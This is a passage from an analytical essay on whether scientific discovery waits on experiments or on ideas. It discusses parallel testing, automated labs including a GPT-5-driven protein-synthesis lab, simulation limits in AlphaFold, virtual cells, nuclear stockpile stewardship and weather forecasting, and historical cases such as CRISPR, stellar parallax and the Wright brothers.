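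A laboratory version of Nemirovski's surface is a system in which only the worst problem is visible. Suppose ten of a bacterium's chemical reactions are too slow, and its growth always depends on the slowest of them. Each reaction has a hundred possible fixes, one of which works. A researcher who tests a hundred fixes in a night will find the one for the slowest reaction, but she learns nothing about the other nine reactions, because fixing them makes no difference yet. Fixing all ten this way takes ten nights and 1,000 tests. She could find two fixes a night by testing every pair, but that would take 10,000 tests a night, or 50,000 altogether. Finding all ten in one night would take 10²⁰ tests. A way to measure each reaction separately would be much better, because all 1,000 tests could then run on the same night.

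The number of variables also matters. Liu's results show this for *weakly convex* surfaces, which may have several dips but can't curve downwards too sharply. With many variables, halving the allowed error multiplies the number of rounds by 16. With one variable, it adds a few rounds at most, and making more queries per round reduces the number of rounds by the same formula as in the threshold search. Ten evenly spaced tests cover one variable fairly well, but covering every combination of ten levels takes a million tests for six variables and ten billion for ten.

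Balkanski and Singer mention other problems in which parallel work helps a lot. One is minimising a sum of separate parts that different machines can work on. Another is choosing the best set of items, such as sensor locations, when each addition helps less than the one before. For a thousand possible locations, newer methods find a good set in about ten rounds instead of a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

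### Automated laboratories

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses, carries out and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set domain. The results of one batch determine what the machine tests next. King traces the design to Eve, a robot he helped build for early drug discovery, which screened compounds and used the results to choose others.

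Reports on such laboratories usually give their throughput. One example collected by Hebenstreit and colleagues is a machine that picks 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour, more than 20 times as fast as by hand. It would greatly help someone with thousands of colonies to sort, but the colonies still have to grow first. Another robotic system made a complete set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. This speedup is smaller, a factor of 1.7, but it measures how much sooner the chemists had the compounds they wanted.

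In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a robotic chemist that did 688 experiments in eight days. It searched for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The mixtures could vary in ten ways. The robot tested them in batches, and an algorithm used the results so far to choose the next batch. The best mixtures it found were about six times as active as those it started with.

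At sixteen samples a batch, the 688 experiments made 43 batches, or about one batch every four and a half hours. A person would have needed about half a day per experiment, or 344 working days in all, which is where the fortyfold gain comes from. Handling sixteen samples at once accounts for a factor of 16, and working faster and through the night accounts for the remaining factor of 2.7. If every experiment had depended on the one before and taken as long as a batch, the robot would have needed about 128 days, making it 2.7 times as fast as the chemist instead of 43 times.

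In a much larger project of this kind, reported in February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make *cell-free protein synthesis* cheaper. In this method, protein-making machinery taken out of cells works in a test tube. According to R&D World, GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, and robots prepared them on plates with 384 small wells, kept them warm and measured how strongly they glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. GPT-5 then analysed the data and designed the next set of mixtures.

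*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026), a preprint, reports that the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates over six months. It ran six rounds of about 6,000 mixtures each, an average of one round a month. The ingredients for a gram of protein cost $422 with the best mixture, compared with $698 in the best earlier published result, from a team led by Michael Jewett. Each litre also yielded 27% more protein.

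It is hard to say how much of this came from running so many tests. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, points out that the largest improvement came at the third step, when several things changed together. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the Jewett team's preprint, and Ginkgo's staff introduced a better DNA template and a better cell extract. People also chose the problem, set limits on the experiments GPT-5 could design, prepared the reagents and loaded the machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. Both companies had reasons to present the project favourably. Ginkgo now sells the improved mixture, and Buntz (2026), in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*, notes that it also sells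 the robotic equipment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* argues that "the bottleneck is iteration" in much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. The project's six rounds in six months are weak evidence for that. Each round had a very large number of tests, but the Liverpool robot completed seven times as many rounds in eight days. Cell-free reactions typically take hours, so most of each month must have gone to other things, such as preparing reagents and getting nearly a hundred plates through the machines. If Ginkgo could cut each round from a month to a week, the six rounds would take six weeks. The published comparison with another team covers cost but not time, so it doesn't show whether the project was faster than it would have been with human chemists.

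### What parallel work costs

Whether running many tests at once is worth the money depends on how much delay costs. Suppose each test in the threshold search costs $10, and each night of waiting costs the company $500 in salaries and rent. Of the plans with 1, 9, 99 and 999 tests a night, the plan with 9 tests is the cheapest at $3,540, and the plan with 999 is the most expensive at $20,980. If each night of delay costs $50,000, perhaps because a factory is standing idle, the plan with 999 tests becomes the cheapest, at about $120,000 compared with about $1 million for one test a night.

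Automation reduces these costs less than one might expect, because it removes much of the labour but every well still needs chemicals and space on a plate. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty expects more and more experiments to run in automated laboratories where reagents and other supplies make up most of the cost. This is one reason Ginkgo wanted cheaper protein synthesis.

Many of the tests in a wide round are also unnecessary. When the chemist runs 999 tests on the first night, she learns everything she needs from the two settings on either side of the threshold, and the other 997 only confirm what those two already imply. She had to run them all because she didn't know which two would matter. In a medical trial, not waiting means that more patients receive the worse treatment before anyone has seen the results. In the table for 10,000 patients, this makes the regret more than four times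 as high with two batches as with one patient at a time.

Mistakes can also ruin more experiments at once. A contaminated reagent spoils a single test for someone who runs one a night, but it can spoil all 999 tests in a wide round. In Ginkgo's laboratory, software checked every design before the robots ran it, partly to catch nonsensical experiments proposed by GPT-5. Such a check can't help when researchers later learn something that makes a well-designed batch less useful. Ginkgo's robots had tested thousands of mixtures before the staff introduced the better cell extract, and the best mixture for the old extract may not be the best for the new one.

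## Can simulation replace physical experiments?

The microbiologist still has to grow her plates, even if she grows many at once. If a computer could predict how her bacterium would respond to each genetic change, she could skip some of them. Engineers already work this way when they plan a space probe's route to Saturn. They simulate thousands of routes before choosing one to fly.

They can do this because physicists know the law of gravity, because calculating a route takes little computing power, and because earlier missions have checked such calculations over similar distances and speeds. Most experiments fail at least one of these conditions. Nobody knows all the ways a cell regulates its genes, so equations for a whole cell can't be written down. For a single protein, physicists do know the laws, but the calculation is enormous. A simulation that tracks every atom advances in steps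 of about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a protein that folds in a millisecond needs 500 billion steps. Around 2010 Anton, a supercomputer built for this purpose, simulated roughly ten microseconds of a small protein's motion per day. That is nearly ten billion times slower than the protein itself, whereas Kelly expected simulations to run much faster than the real thing.

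A model can also fail outside the range where someone has checked it. A program that predicts airflow over a slow aircraft may ignore the compression of air, which hardly matters at low speed. Its predictions would be badly wrong near the speed of sound, where shock waves form.

### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses the order of a protein's amino acids to predict where its atoms are. It is a neural network that learned from known examples which shapes go with which sequences, so it avoids the 500 billion steps of simulating the folding.

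In 2020, entrants in a regular competition predicted the structures of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories had already determined these structures but not yet published them. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. A laboratory may need months or years to determine one structure.

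AlphaFold 2 learned from measured protein structures. If 100,000 of them took one researcher six months each, they represent 50,000 years of laboratory work. AlphaFold also compares the sequences of related proteins from many species. Two amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution, so these sequences contain clues about the protein's shape.

AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures have not made laboratory work unnecessary. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with X-ray measurements. Even where AlphaFold's confidence score was highest, errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about a tenth of these high-confidence predictions were too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. AlphaFold 2 also gives little information about how a protein moves, and it often predicts almost the same shape for a mutant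 that is too unstable to hold it. Still, a biologist who needs only the approximate shape of an ordinary protein can often skip the experiment.

### Virtual cells

A *virtual cell* is a model that predicts how a cell responds when someone alters a gene or adds a drug. Most current ones are designed to predict the results of one kind of experiment, Perturb-seq, in which a laboratory alters different genes in different cells and measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell.

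Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. Five of the seven were foundation models, which their developers had trained on data from large numbers of cells. In the first test, the models had to predict what happens in leukaemia cells when a laboratory raises the activity of two genes together. They could learn from 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and the test used another 62 pairs. The simple rule was to add up the separate effects on a logarithmic scale:

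predicted activity = activity with gene A raised + activity with gene B raised − activity in untreated cells

If a third gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A raised and 7 with B raised, the rule predicts 8 with both raised. All seven models had larger errors than this rule.

Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict when the genes will have a surprising effect together, which is often what a biologist wants to know. The data contained 5,035 such surprises out of a possible 124,000, and the models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts the activity of untreated cells.

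In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of altering genes that were missing from their training data. None consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average response in the training data. A linear model that had also learned from Perturb-seq experiments on a different cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing) consistently did best. Training on unaltered cells helped only a little. As with AlphaFold, data from past experiments of the right kind helped most.

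Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues invited the models' developers to review their code, so they are less likely to have misused the models. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

Critics replied that the scoring was flawed. Many different genetic changes make cells grow more slowly and switch on the same stress-response genes. Predicting the average response for every gene captures this shared reaction, so it scores well on many measures. Mejia, Miller and colleagues argue in *Diversity by Design* (2025) that common measures reward models for making predictions close to the average. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from October 2025, tested 13 measures on 14 datasets and found that several popular ones were poor at separating good predictions from uninformative ones. On the better measures,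 deep-learning models beat the average and the linear models, and sometimes beat addition.

This is a good reason to think the models learn something about individual genes. But a new measure can mislead too. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a competition in 2025 to predict the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. One of its three measures gave higher scores to predictions that exaggerated the size of every change. Almost every entry did worse than the baseline on another measure, the average error per gene. The winners combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics".

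*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods of predicting how cells respond to alterations, using 25 datasets. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was usually above 0.95, but it was highest when the alteration had hardly changed the cell. One method, PerturbNet, was better than the others at finding which genes responded to a genetic change. No method reliably predicted responses in cell types it had not been trained on.

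*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prediction improves on the average response. For the 100 genes that changed most, it counted how often a method correctly predicted a rise or a fall. In one cell line, a fairly simple statistical method beat the average by 2.31 percentage points. The gain was reproducible and grew with more training data, but it did not appear in a second cell line, and a third dataset was inconclusive. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* suggests that the field keeps getting conflicting answers because a benchmark's result depends on how many of its cases simple rules already predict nearly as well as possible. Such cases made up about 40% of that paper's tests.

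Linear models also continue to do well. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) report that their linear models beat existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge when tested in new cell lines. One version can adapt to a new line from as few as ten measured genes. If that works widely, a laboratory could run a small experiment in each new cell line and predict the remaining results, though it would need to estimate the errors in those predictions.

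Arc's 2026 competition was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had seen only unaltered cells. Arc Institute wrote in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) that it would be "pleasantly surprised" if anyone reached its goal of replacing the experiment that year. Illumina, which sells DNA sequencing equipment, announced in November that it had won with a model that drew on its own Perturb-seq data from more than 200 cell lines. The announcement gives no scores and no comparison with simple rules, so it is evidence that Illumina did better than the other teams but not that laboratories can now skip the experiment.

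Funders are paying for more experiments as well as better models. Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, says that an accurate model of the cell will require "orders of magnitude more data" than exists. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) reports $1.8 billion in commitments from Biohub, two US government agencies and several companies. That total appears to include over $500 million of earlier federal spending on existing data.

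Even an accurate virtual cell of this kind might save less time than expected. Perturb-seq can already test thousands of genes in one experiment, so replacing that experiment would save a lot of money but only one round of waiting. The larger benefit would come from simulating cells that nobody can experiment on properly, such as rare cell types or diseased cells that don't survive in a dish.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

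The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in September 1992, after 1,054 tests by the official count. Its weapons laboratories still had to judge whether ageing weapons would work, so they built some of the world's fastest supercomputers to simulate the explosions, in a programme called stockpile stewardship.

The laboratories could check the simulations against records of the old tests. A program given the design of a weapon that exploded in 1970 should reproduce the measured yield. Agreement is weaker evidence if weapons designers had already adjusted the program to fit that test, as they often did. The physicist Omar Hurricane of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later explained one old mismatch between theory and test data that designers had compensated for with such adjustments. The archive already held the measurements needed to check his explanation, so nobody had to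 explode another weapon. DeBardeleben notes that the weapons laboratories hold records that nobody could assemble elsewhere.

The old tests can't show what happens to a weapon after fifty years in storage, so the laboratories also run new experiments. At Los Alamos, X-ray machines photograph mock weapons as they implode, with other metals in place of the plutonium. In tunnels in Nevada, researchers use explosives to compress real plutonium in arrangements that can't sustain a chain reaction. To study ageing, the laboratories added plutonium-238 to samples of plutonium. It decays about 275 times as fast as the plutonium-239 in weapons, so the samples accumulated radiation damage more than ten times as fast as normal. As with the electronic part in the oven, this works only if faster ageing causes the same kind of damage as normal ageing.

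Simulations can fail under conditions far from those already measured, as they did at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fusion fuel. Simulations had suggested that the facility could reach ignition, where fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver, and its managers aimed to do so by 2012. The early shots fell far short. After ten more years of experiments and redesign, a shot in December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Livermore had excellent physicists and computers throughout, but before these experiments nobody had measured how such small capsules behaved under these conditions.

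Stewardship is therefore good evidence that simulation can replace a programme's most dramatic experiment, at least when the question is whether a well-tested design still works. It is much weaker evidence for new designs, especially those unlike any in the archive.

### Chaos and the weather

Weather forecasters know the relevant laws, have enough computing power to forecast the whole globe several times a day, and check their models against real weather every day. Their forecasts still become useless after a couple of weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic. If errors in the starting measurements double every d days, then

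forecast horizon = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a temperature error of 0.1 °C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4 °C. That takes six doublings, or 12 days. If she measures the starting temperature a thousand times as accurately, the error must double about ten more times (log₂ 1,000) to reach 6.4 °C, so the forecast stays useful for about 32 days. Another thousandfold improvement would again add only about 20 days.

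Each refinement of weather measurements extends forecasts by less than the one before. This is because errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in a large storm, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in 1969. In a standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of the smallest feature that forecasters measure gains 0.63 times as much time as the previous halving. If the first halving gained two days, infinitely many would gain 2 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 5.4 days in total. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days, and that the ultimate limit is around two weeks.

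Machine learning has greatly reduced the computing needed to make a weather forecast and has made forecasts somewhat more accurate. DeepMind trained GraphCast on weather records from 1979 to 2017. In 2023 its developers reported that it could make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and that it had beaten the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 measures. FuXi, a model from Fudan University, produced useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns up to 10.5 days ahead, compared with 9.25 for the conventional model. Some of this improvement may come from blurring, since a model can reduce its average error by smoothing out details it can't predict. The European weather centre began running a machine-learning model alongside its conventional one in 2025.

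It is less clear whether machine learning has changed the two-week limit. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions so that its forecasts fit the weather that followed. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. The true limit could therefore be longer than meteorologists thought. But forecasters can't use this method, because it requires knowing the later weather. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. If GraphCast has the same fault, the 30-day result may be weak evidence about the atmosphere.

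Chaos is a problem for simulation when a researcher needs to know the exact course of events, but some other predictions about a chaotic system are still possible. The atoms in a folding protein move chaotically, but the protein normally ends up in the same shape. A climate model can estimate how warm an average July will be without predicting the weather on any one day.

### Must checking a simulation take as long as the real thing?

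Researchers can sometimes check a simulation faster than the real thing happens, contrary to Kelly's claim on The Technium. GraphCast's developers checked it against the weather of 2018, which they had left out of its training, without waiting another year. Recording that weather had taken the full year, but observers had finished before GraphCast existed.

Old data can be used to test a simulation only if it covers the conditions in question, is well documented, and hasn't already been used to fit the model. DeBardeleben writes that researchers can use records from one project to test claims from another, especially if the records include how the instruments were calibrated, and that a large archive with poor descriptions may be less useful than a small, clear one.

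How long a check takes can also have little to do with how fast the process is. Many proteins fold in less than a second, but a laboratory may take a year to measure the resulting shape. Better microscopes would shorten that check.

Kelly's claim holds best for slow outcomes that nobody has yet observed. If a new drug works unlike any earlier one, there are no records of what it does to people after ten years. Researchers can check some predictions within months, such as its effect on blood pressure, but they must wait ten years to check the ten-year prediction unless they find a faster process that can reliably substitute for the slow one.

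A check at the normal pace can still save time if it runs alongside other work. Suppose the microbiologist has a simulation that predicts each plate's result correctly with probability p. She uses it to guess the results of all ten rounds, then prepares all ten plates and grows them on the same night. In the morning she reads them in order. As long as each result matches the prediction, the next plate is the one she would have chosen anyway. At the first wrong prediction she discards the later plates and starts again from the true result. Each wrong prediction costs one more night, except in the last round, where nothing depends on it. If the errors are independent,

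average number of nights = 1 + 9 × (1 − p)

With a simulation that is right 90% of the time, she finishes in 1.9 nights on average instead of ten. With one that is right 50% of the time, she needs 5.5 nights. She still checks every prediction by growing bacteria at their usual speed, but she doesn't have to wait for one check to finish before starting the next. If the simulation were always wrong, she would still finish in ten nights, but she would have grown 55 plates instead of ten.

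## Have past discoveries waited for ideas or for experiments?

One way to test whether a discovery waited for an idea or an experiment is to compare when somebody first had the idea with when the data or instruments needed to confirm it became available. If the idea came decades earlier, the discovery was waiting for a measurement, and faster thinking about the same question would have gained little. If the data came first, a better reasoner could have made the discovery sooner. These dates can mislead, though, because somebody has to think of the instrument, so a wait for an instrument can partly be a wait for an idea.

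### Three long waits for a measurement

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth goes round the sun. If it does, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against distant ones during the year, an effect called *stellar parallax*. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement 295 years later, in 1838.

The parallax shift is tiny, about 0.75 arcseconds even for the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, had typical errors of about 60 arcseconds. He couldn't see Alpha Centauri from Denmark, but even if he could, and his errors had been purely random, he would have needed about 160,000 readings to make the signal five times as large as the noise.

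By 1729 the English astronomer James Bradley thought his instrument was good enough for him to have noticed a parallax of one arcsecond. From then on, a better choice of star might have helped. Bradley watched a star that passed almost directly over London, but it was far too distant for him to detect its parallax. Bessel chose a faint star that moves unusually fast across the sky, which suggested that it was close. Thomas Henderson had measured Alpha Centauri from South Africa in the early 1830s but didn't publish until 1839. Better reasoning might therefore have shortened the last century of the wait by some decades, but it probably wouldn't have shortened the first two centuries.

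Most astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before stellar parallax was measured in 1838, because the work of Kepler and Newton explained the motions of the planets so well. While looking for parallax, Bradley also found a different shift in the stars' apparent positions, caused by the Earth's motion. A missing measurement delays a field less when other evidence can answer the same question.

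In 1916, Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, ripples in space that moving masses produce. The American observatory LIGO first detected one in 2015. This required measuring a change in the distance between mirrors that was a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton (Krauss 2026, *Discovery tools*).

Part of that 99-year wait was due to unsettled theory. Einstein doubted in 1936 that gravitational waves existed, and physicists argued into the late 1950s about whether they carried energy. But settling the argument in 1920 would not have produced a detector, since nobody had a laser until 1960. Rainer Weiss analysed the main sources of noise in a laser detector in 1972, and the next 43 years went mostly to engineering and fundraising. LIGO's first version ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting anything. Better engineers might have shortened this period, though they would still have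 had to build each design to find out how noisy it was. Physicists did get indirect evidence sooner. By the end of the 1970s they had observed two dense stars whose orbit was shrinking at the rate Einstein's theory predicted if the waves were carrying energy away.

The Higgs boson is the best example of Kelly's point about colliders. In 1964 several physicists independently proposed the mechanism that implies this particle, a case that also appears in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the particle's discovery in 2012. The theory didn't predict the particle's mass, so physicists couldn't work out from it how powerful a collider they needed. A political decision may also have delayed the discovery by some years. In 1993 the United States cancelled a partly built collider designed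 for nearly three times the energy of the one that found the Higgs.

### CRISPR

Amodei draws the opposite lesson from biology. He thinks that a fairly small number of discoveries drive most of its progress, and that having many more talented researchers could make these discoveries come at least ten times as fast. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many discoveries could have come years earlier, as with the 25-year delay before biologists used CRISPR for gene editing.

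That figure is about right, but nobody knew what CRISPR was when the 25 years began in the 1980s. *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* (Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre, 2018) describes how Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues came across it while studying an unrelated gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1987 they reported a short DNA sequence whose five copies were separated by different stretches of DNA, now called *spacers*. Reading this region precisely took several months, compared with a day now.

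Ishino and colleagues write that biologists could hardly have predicted CRISPR's function when it was discovered, because they had too few other DNA sequences for comparison. Many spacers are copies of DNA from viruses that once attacked the bacterium's ancestors, and nobody can recognise such a copy without the virus's sequence. According to Lander, in *The Heroes of CRISPR*, the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica had already searched the public databases for matches and found none. He tried again in August 2003, when the databases were larger, and checked 4,500 spacers within a week. Only 88 resembled any known DNA, but two thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA.

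So even in 2003, only about one spacer in fifty had a match. At that rate, the four spacers in Ishino's sequence would have produced 0.08 matches on average, and the databases of 1987 were far smaller. This estimate is rough because biologists had studied the viruses of *E. coli* more than most. Still, even an excellent reasoner in 1987 could probably have proposed an immune system only as one guess among several. A better reasoner might have suggested sequencing more viruses, but sequencing was slow then.

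The 25 years break down roughly as follows:

| Period | What happened | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2003 | Biologists found the repeats in many microbes and guessed wrongly at their purpose | Too few known DNA sequences, and few people looking |
| 2003–2005 | Four journals rejected Mojica's paper, and a fifth took another year | Editors and reviewers |
| 2005–2007 | Researchers exposed dairy bacteria to viruses and found new spacers in the survivors | An experiment |
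| 2007–2012 | Laboratories worked out what CRISPR cuts, which protein cuts it and which molecules guide the cut | A series of experiments, many of which built on earlier ones |

The idea of using CRISPR to edit genes came soon after people learned what CRISPR did. In 2008, a year after the experiment on dairy bacteria, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that CRISPR attacks DNA and predicted that it could be useful outside bacteria. They applied for a patent that covered gene editing but eventually abandoned the application because they had too little experimental evidence.

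A better reasoner might have shortened the next four years. Marraffini and Sontheimer briefly considered rebuilding the system in a test tube, but their bacterium's version involved nine genes and was poorly understood. The dairy bacteria had a simpler version that cuts with a single protein, and someone who saw its advantages in 2008 could have focused on it. But that version also needs a second guide molecule, which nobody knew about until Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel reported it in 2011, after using a new sequencing method to catalogue a bacterium's RNA. Feng Zhang got a weak effect in human cells within about two months of first hearing about CRISPR in February 2011, then spent another year making it reliable. He published in January 2013.

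Better judgement alone might have saved perhaps five of the 25 years, mostly through better decisions by journals and a better choice of which bacterium to study. More researchers might have saved more time, since Lander credits about a dozen scientists and their collaborators with the whole development, and only a handful of groups in the world worked on CRISPR in the late 2000s. This supports Amodei's view that biology would gain from many more capable researchers, but only weakly supports his claim that the discovery could have been made in the 1980s.

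Eric Lander's account has critics. He led the Broad Institute, Zhang's employer and a party to a patent dispute over CRISPR, and MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist's Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) notes that readers may see his history as favoring one side. The dispute is mainly about credit for the last steps, and Ishino and colleagues give much the same order of events up to 2007.

Amodei's point about repeat discoverers has some force, because several of them would be hard to explain by luck. If 100 major discoveries fell at random among 10,000 equally able biologists, we would expect only about 0.5 biologists to make two or more. But success also brings money, equipment and good students, so a biologist with the best microscope might make several discoveries without being cleverer than the rest. Krauss also looked at the ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel Prize discoveries,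 and found that most of their inventors were relatively unknown and hadn't made a major discovery before.

### Cheap inventions that came late

Some of those ten tools are better examples of waiting for an idea than CRISPR is. By Krauss's estimate, most of them cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, apparently leaving out salaries. In 1912 Max von Laue's X-ray diffraction experiment showed that crystals scatter X-rays into patterns, which physicists soon used to work out how the atoms are arranged. The experiment required an X-ray tube, a crystal and a photographic plate, all of which physicists had had since Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. For much of those 17 years they disagreed about whether X-rays were waves, a question the experiment could have helped to settle.

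Another candidate is PCR, a method of copying a piece of DNA millions of times, which Kary Mullis developed in the 1980s with a test tube, a few reagents and a source of heat. Kjell Kleppe and colleagues had described much the same principle in 1971. But PCR needs short pieces of made-to-order DNA to start each copy, and in 1971 chemists could make these only slowly and biologists knew few sequences to copy. Both problems became much easier around 1980, so the avoidable delay was probably only a few years.

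### Faster ways to test

The Wright brothers made much faster progress on their aeroplane once they had a better way to test wings, though American children learn the story as one of lone genius (Lemley, *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*). In 1900 and 1901 the brothers took one new glider a year to the beach at Kitty Hawk, and both gliders produced far less lift than they had calculated. In autumn 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end. They tried up to 200 small model wings in it in about two months, which cut the time needed to test a wing shape from a year to well under a day.

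The Wright brothers also found that a standard constant in the lift formula, 0.005, should be about 0.0033. With the old value, a designer expected about 1.5 times as much lift as the wing would produce. The brothers' next glider flew well, and they made their first powered flight in December 1903. Francis Wenham had built a wind tunnel in 1871, so someone else could have used this method decades earlier. That would have led to good gliders, but powered flight also needed a light engine, which engineers could hardly have built before the 1890s.

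The search for an ammonia catalyst depended on how fast chemists could test candidates. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser, from nitrogen and hydrogen. His best catalyst was osmium, which was far too rare for industry. At the German chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team tested possible substitutes in small reactors running side by side. By early 1912 they had done about 6,500 tests on 2,500 mixtures, or around seven tests a day.

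Early in its search for an ammonia catalyst, the BASF team found that a Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well and realised that its impurities were responsible. This led them to iron with small amounts of other compounds, and ammonia plants still use similar catalysts. No theory available in 1909 could have predicted the recipe. Quantum mechanics didn't exist yet, and chemists didn't work out in detail how the catalyst works until the 1970s and 1980s. But the team had a good recipe within about a year, so a perfect theory of catalysis would not have saved much more time than that. BASF opened its first plant in 1913, and much of the remaining time went to building reactors that could withstand hot hydrogen at high pressure.

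The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, saved time by pursuing several routes at once. In 1942 its leaders didn't know which method of making bomb fuel would work, so they built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium. They also worked on two bomb designs. In the simpler one, a gun fired one piece of fuel into another. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the gun. Glenn Seaborg had warned of this possibility in 1943, but nobody could measure the effect properly until a reactor had made enough plutonium. A small group had already spent a year on the second design, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, so the project could switch to it and test a bomb in July 1945.

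This speed was expensive. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, and some of the work produced nothing useful. Governments also paid for speed in 2020, when they funded COVID-19 vaccine factories before the trials had finished.

### Several people at the same time

CRISPR was also a *multiple discovery*, one that several people make independently. Three groups published evidence for its immune role in 2005, and two got it to cut DNA in a test tube in 2012. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiple discoveries. Kevin Kelly, who wrote *Thinkism*, says in his 2010 book on technology that their cases ran from 1420 to 1901 and that at least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether that invention wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked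 the list for being vague about what counts as the same idea.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), he thought that discoveries with a single discoverer were the exception that needed explaining.

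The time between independent discoveries of the same thing gives a rough estimate of how long it had been possible to discover. Suppose that, once a discovery becomes possible, scientists would make it independently every T years on average. The first discovery then comes after T years on average, and the second another T years later. If the second usually comes within a year of the first, the discovery had probably been possible for only about a year. This estimate is biased towards short waits, because people remember discoveries made close together and because many researchers stop looking once someone else has published. It also applies only to reasoners like the ones who made the discovery. For a much better reasoner, the discovery might have been possible earlier, with less data.

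Multiple discoveries don't prove that a discovery was inevitable, either. Suppose that each possible discovery has one discoverer on average and that people work independently. The number of discoverers then follows the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often rare, independent events occur:

| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 18% |
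| 3 or more | 8% |

About 42% of the discoveries people make would have more than one discoverer, yet people would still miss over a third of all possible discoveries.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that multiple discoveries don't follow a Poisson distribution. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the older one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. A few predecessors had far more successors than a Poisson distribution predicts, and Merton's list of 264 cases showed the same long tail.

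Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their data can't establish that. One of their examples is a pair of 1953 papers on the structure of DNA, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. The papers were not independent, since Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* found a related problem in a check of 80 papers. Of these, 34 acknowledged an independent simultaneous discovery, but another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications. The newsletter Measure for Measure adds that scientists in a field learn the same background knowledge, so they may reach the same result even if a field with a different history would have taken another path.

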